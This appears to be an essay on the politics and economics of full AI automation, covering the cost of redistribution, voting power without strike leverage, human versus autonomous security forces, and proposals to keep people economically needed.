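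The smaller payment still shows that governments support some people who have never been useful to an employer. Sympathy may explain this, though disabled people and their families also vote. Foreign aid is a closer test of sympathy alone, because the recipients can't vote in the donor country and have never paid its taxes. Rich donor countries gave about 0.33 percent of their national income in aid in 2024. People presumably feel more sympathy for their neighbours than for strangers abroad, so this figure is a low estimate of what sympathy would provide at home.

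Today most people who pay for pensions expect to need a pension themselves. Under full automation, the owners of capital would pay for transfers, and most of them would not expect to need the transfers themselves. But recipients would have more voting power than pensioners have now, because they would make up nearly the whole electorate.

### What redistribution would cost

In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tabarrok calculates the transfer that would leave workers as a group no worse off after ten years than they would be without AI. He assumes that without AI, GDP per person would grow 2 percent a year and workers would receive 60 percent of GDP.

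| View of AI | Growth per year | Labour share after ten years | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It replaces few workers and adds little to output | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| It also creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| It displaces three quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |

With growth at 10 percent, the economy becomes more than twice as large as it would have been, so a small part of it makes up for a large fall in the labour share. Tabarrok does not calculate the transfer for full automation, but the same arithmetic applies. If wages fell to nothing and growth was 10 percent, the transfer would be 28 percent of GDP after ten years, 13 percent after twenty and 6 percent after thirty. Governments in rich countries already collect about a third of GDP in taxes. At that growth rate they could probably afford the payments, although people who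 received only the transfer would fall far behind the owners.

Tabarrok suggests that part of the compensation could come from replacing payroll taxes, which raise about 6 percent of American GDP, with a consumption tax. The change would help only people who still earn wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that today's main taxes, which fall on labour income and consumption, may raise less just when governments most need to redistribute.

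Korinek and colleagues estimate that restoring office workers' pay in their extreme scenario would cost about 9 percent of GDP, and say that compensation on this scale for technological change has no precedent. Tabarrok replies that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and that Britain paid slave owners roughly 5 percent of GDP when it abolished slavery. Britain's payment shows that a government can find the money, but also that the money may go to those with political influence, since the enslaved people received nothing.

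### Votes without strikes

Workers who walk out cost their employer money the same day. People who live on payments from the state have nothing similar to withhold, so they depend on elections, courts and the trouble they can cause. They have not always been sure of a vote either, since British men who received poor relief could lose theirs until 1918.

Scott Alexander makes the best case for relying on votes in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Voters now oppose wealth taxes partly because the economy needs capitalism to grow, but he doubts they would be as generous to immortal plutocrats who did no work. He thinks it "pretty likely" that governments would tax such people until their advantage disappeared. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should be easier once governments no longer have to reward hard work. The legal paper *How to Count AIs*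 (2026) also predicts that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue but think they could matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, until few citizens could follow or challenge the result. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also fears that democracy could fail once the economy no longer needs most people. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he tells billionaires that if they do not support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". This warning can persuade them only while they still have reason to fear a mob.

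### Would governments still need human soldiers?

Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. But one refusal is not always enough. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters in May 1989, the Chinese army imprisoned him and sent other commanders.

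Because an army of drones might never refuse an order, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) proposes rules that would make autonomous weapons respond to court orders and legislation. Alexander suggests checking whether developers tell their AI systems to obey the company or the government when the two conflict. Systems that obeyed the government would protect citizens against a company that tried to seize power, but not against the government itself.

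A country could also choose to keep people in its security forces. This would put an army at a disadvantage against foreign machines, but police officers do not have to fight them. A law requiring human officers to carry out arrests would cost a rich country little. A government that planned to abuse its power would want to repeal the law, so it would have to be difficult to change.

Trammell and Patel suggest that people not needed for production could still demand a say if they could do enough damage. They give the example of engineered viruses, though they hope for something less dangerous. In a comment on their essay, the *Gradual Disempowerment* team replies that biological weapons endanger people much more than a state run by machines, and that a government afraid of its people would have reason to want fewer of them. This reply is convincing, and a government could also use the threat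 to justify watching everyone.

### Keeping people needed for longer

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine doubt that people without power can stay secure for long, however comfortable the arrangement. Their remedies therefore aim to keep people economically useful. They want developers to build AI that helps individuals do more, including systems that people own and run themselves, though an AI system that helps with most of a job may later learn to do the rest. They also call for stronger democratic institutions and for technical defences against AI catastrophes, partly so that governments have less reason to put AI under the control of a few.

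A group of economists made a similar appeal in July 2026 in a four-sentence statement, *We Must Act Now*. It warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It called for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans", as quoted in MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026). More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed.

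The statement did not specify which policies to adopt. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed it, told Guggenheim (2026, *AI's Economic Reckoning*) that it was "too weak" because it contained no principle for governments to follow. He wants companies to design AI to assist workers rather than replace them. Daron Acemoglu, another signatory, expects AI to be able to do about 10 percent of jobs within ten years and considers Amodei's much higher forecasts for entry-level jobs unrealistic.

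Trammell and Patel think that trying to keep human labour scarce forever is hopeless, because the higher wages rise, the more a company can earn by building a machine that replaces workers. Steering AI could still delay full automation. Amodei likewise describes his proposals as ways to gain time. They include insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs and tax incentives for firms that avoid layoffs. For a lasting fall in the demand for labour, he suggests a basic income or capital accounts for everyone.

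### Acting while people still have leverage

Time helps only if people use it to secure other protection. The argument for acting early is that workers can bargain for lasting rights only while a strike still hurts owners. Suppose a general strike could cost owners 40 units this year, 30 next year, 20 the year after, then 10, and nothing from the fifth year on. If workers use the threat to raise their pay each year, they can gain at most 100 in total. If they use it now to obtain a permanent payment of 15 a year, they are better off from the seventh year, provided the owners keep paying. But from the fifth year on, workers can no longer enforce that payment by striking.

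An early agreement therefore also needs something that deters people from breaking it, such as courts that the police obey or elections that can remove a government. This makes control over the police and the army more urgent than the size of any payment.

Alexander reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. Campaigners for wealth taxes have had little success, and he thinks a government that stays democratic through the transition would tax the owners anyway, so he would concentrate on keeping it democratic. This is sensible for tax rates, which a parliament can change in a year, but less so for a worldwide tax on capital, because a country that had already attracted most of the world's capital would have little reason to agree to one.

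Governments that act early may also choose the wrong remedy. If Growiec and colleagues are right, a government that relied on taxing AI services would later find that the tax raised very little. Most voters have had little reason to demand action yet, because the labour market has changed so little. Anton Korinek, an organiser of the July statement, argues in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", because societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.
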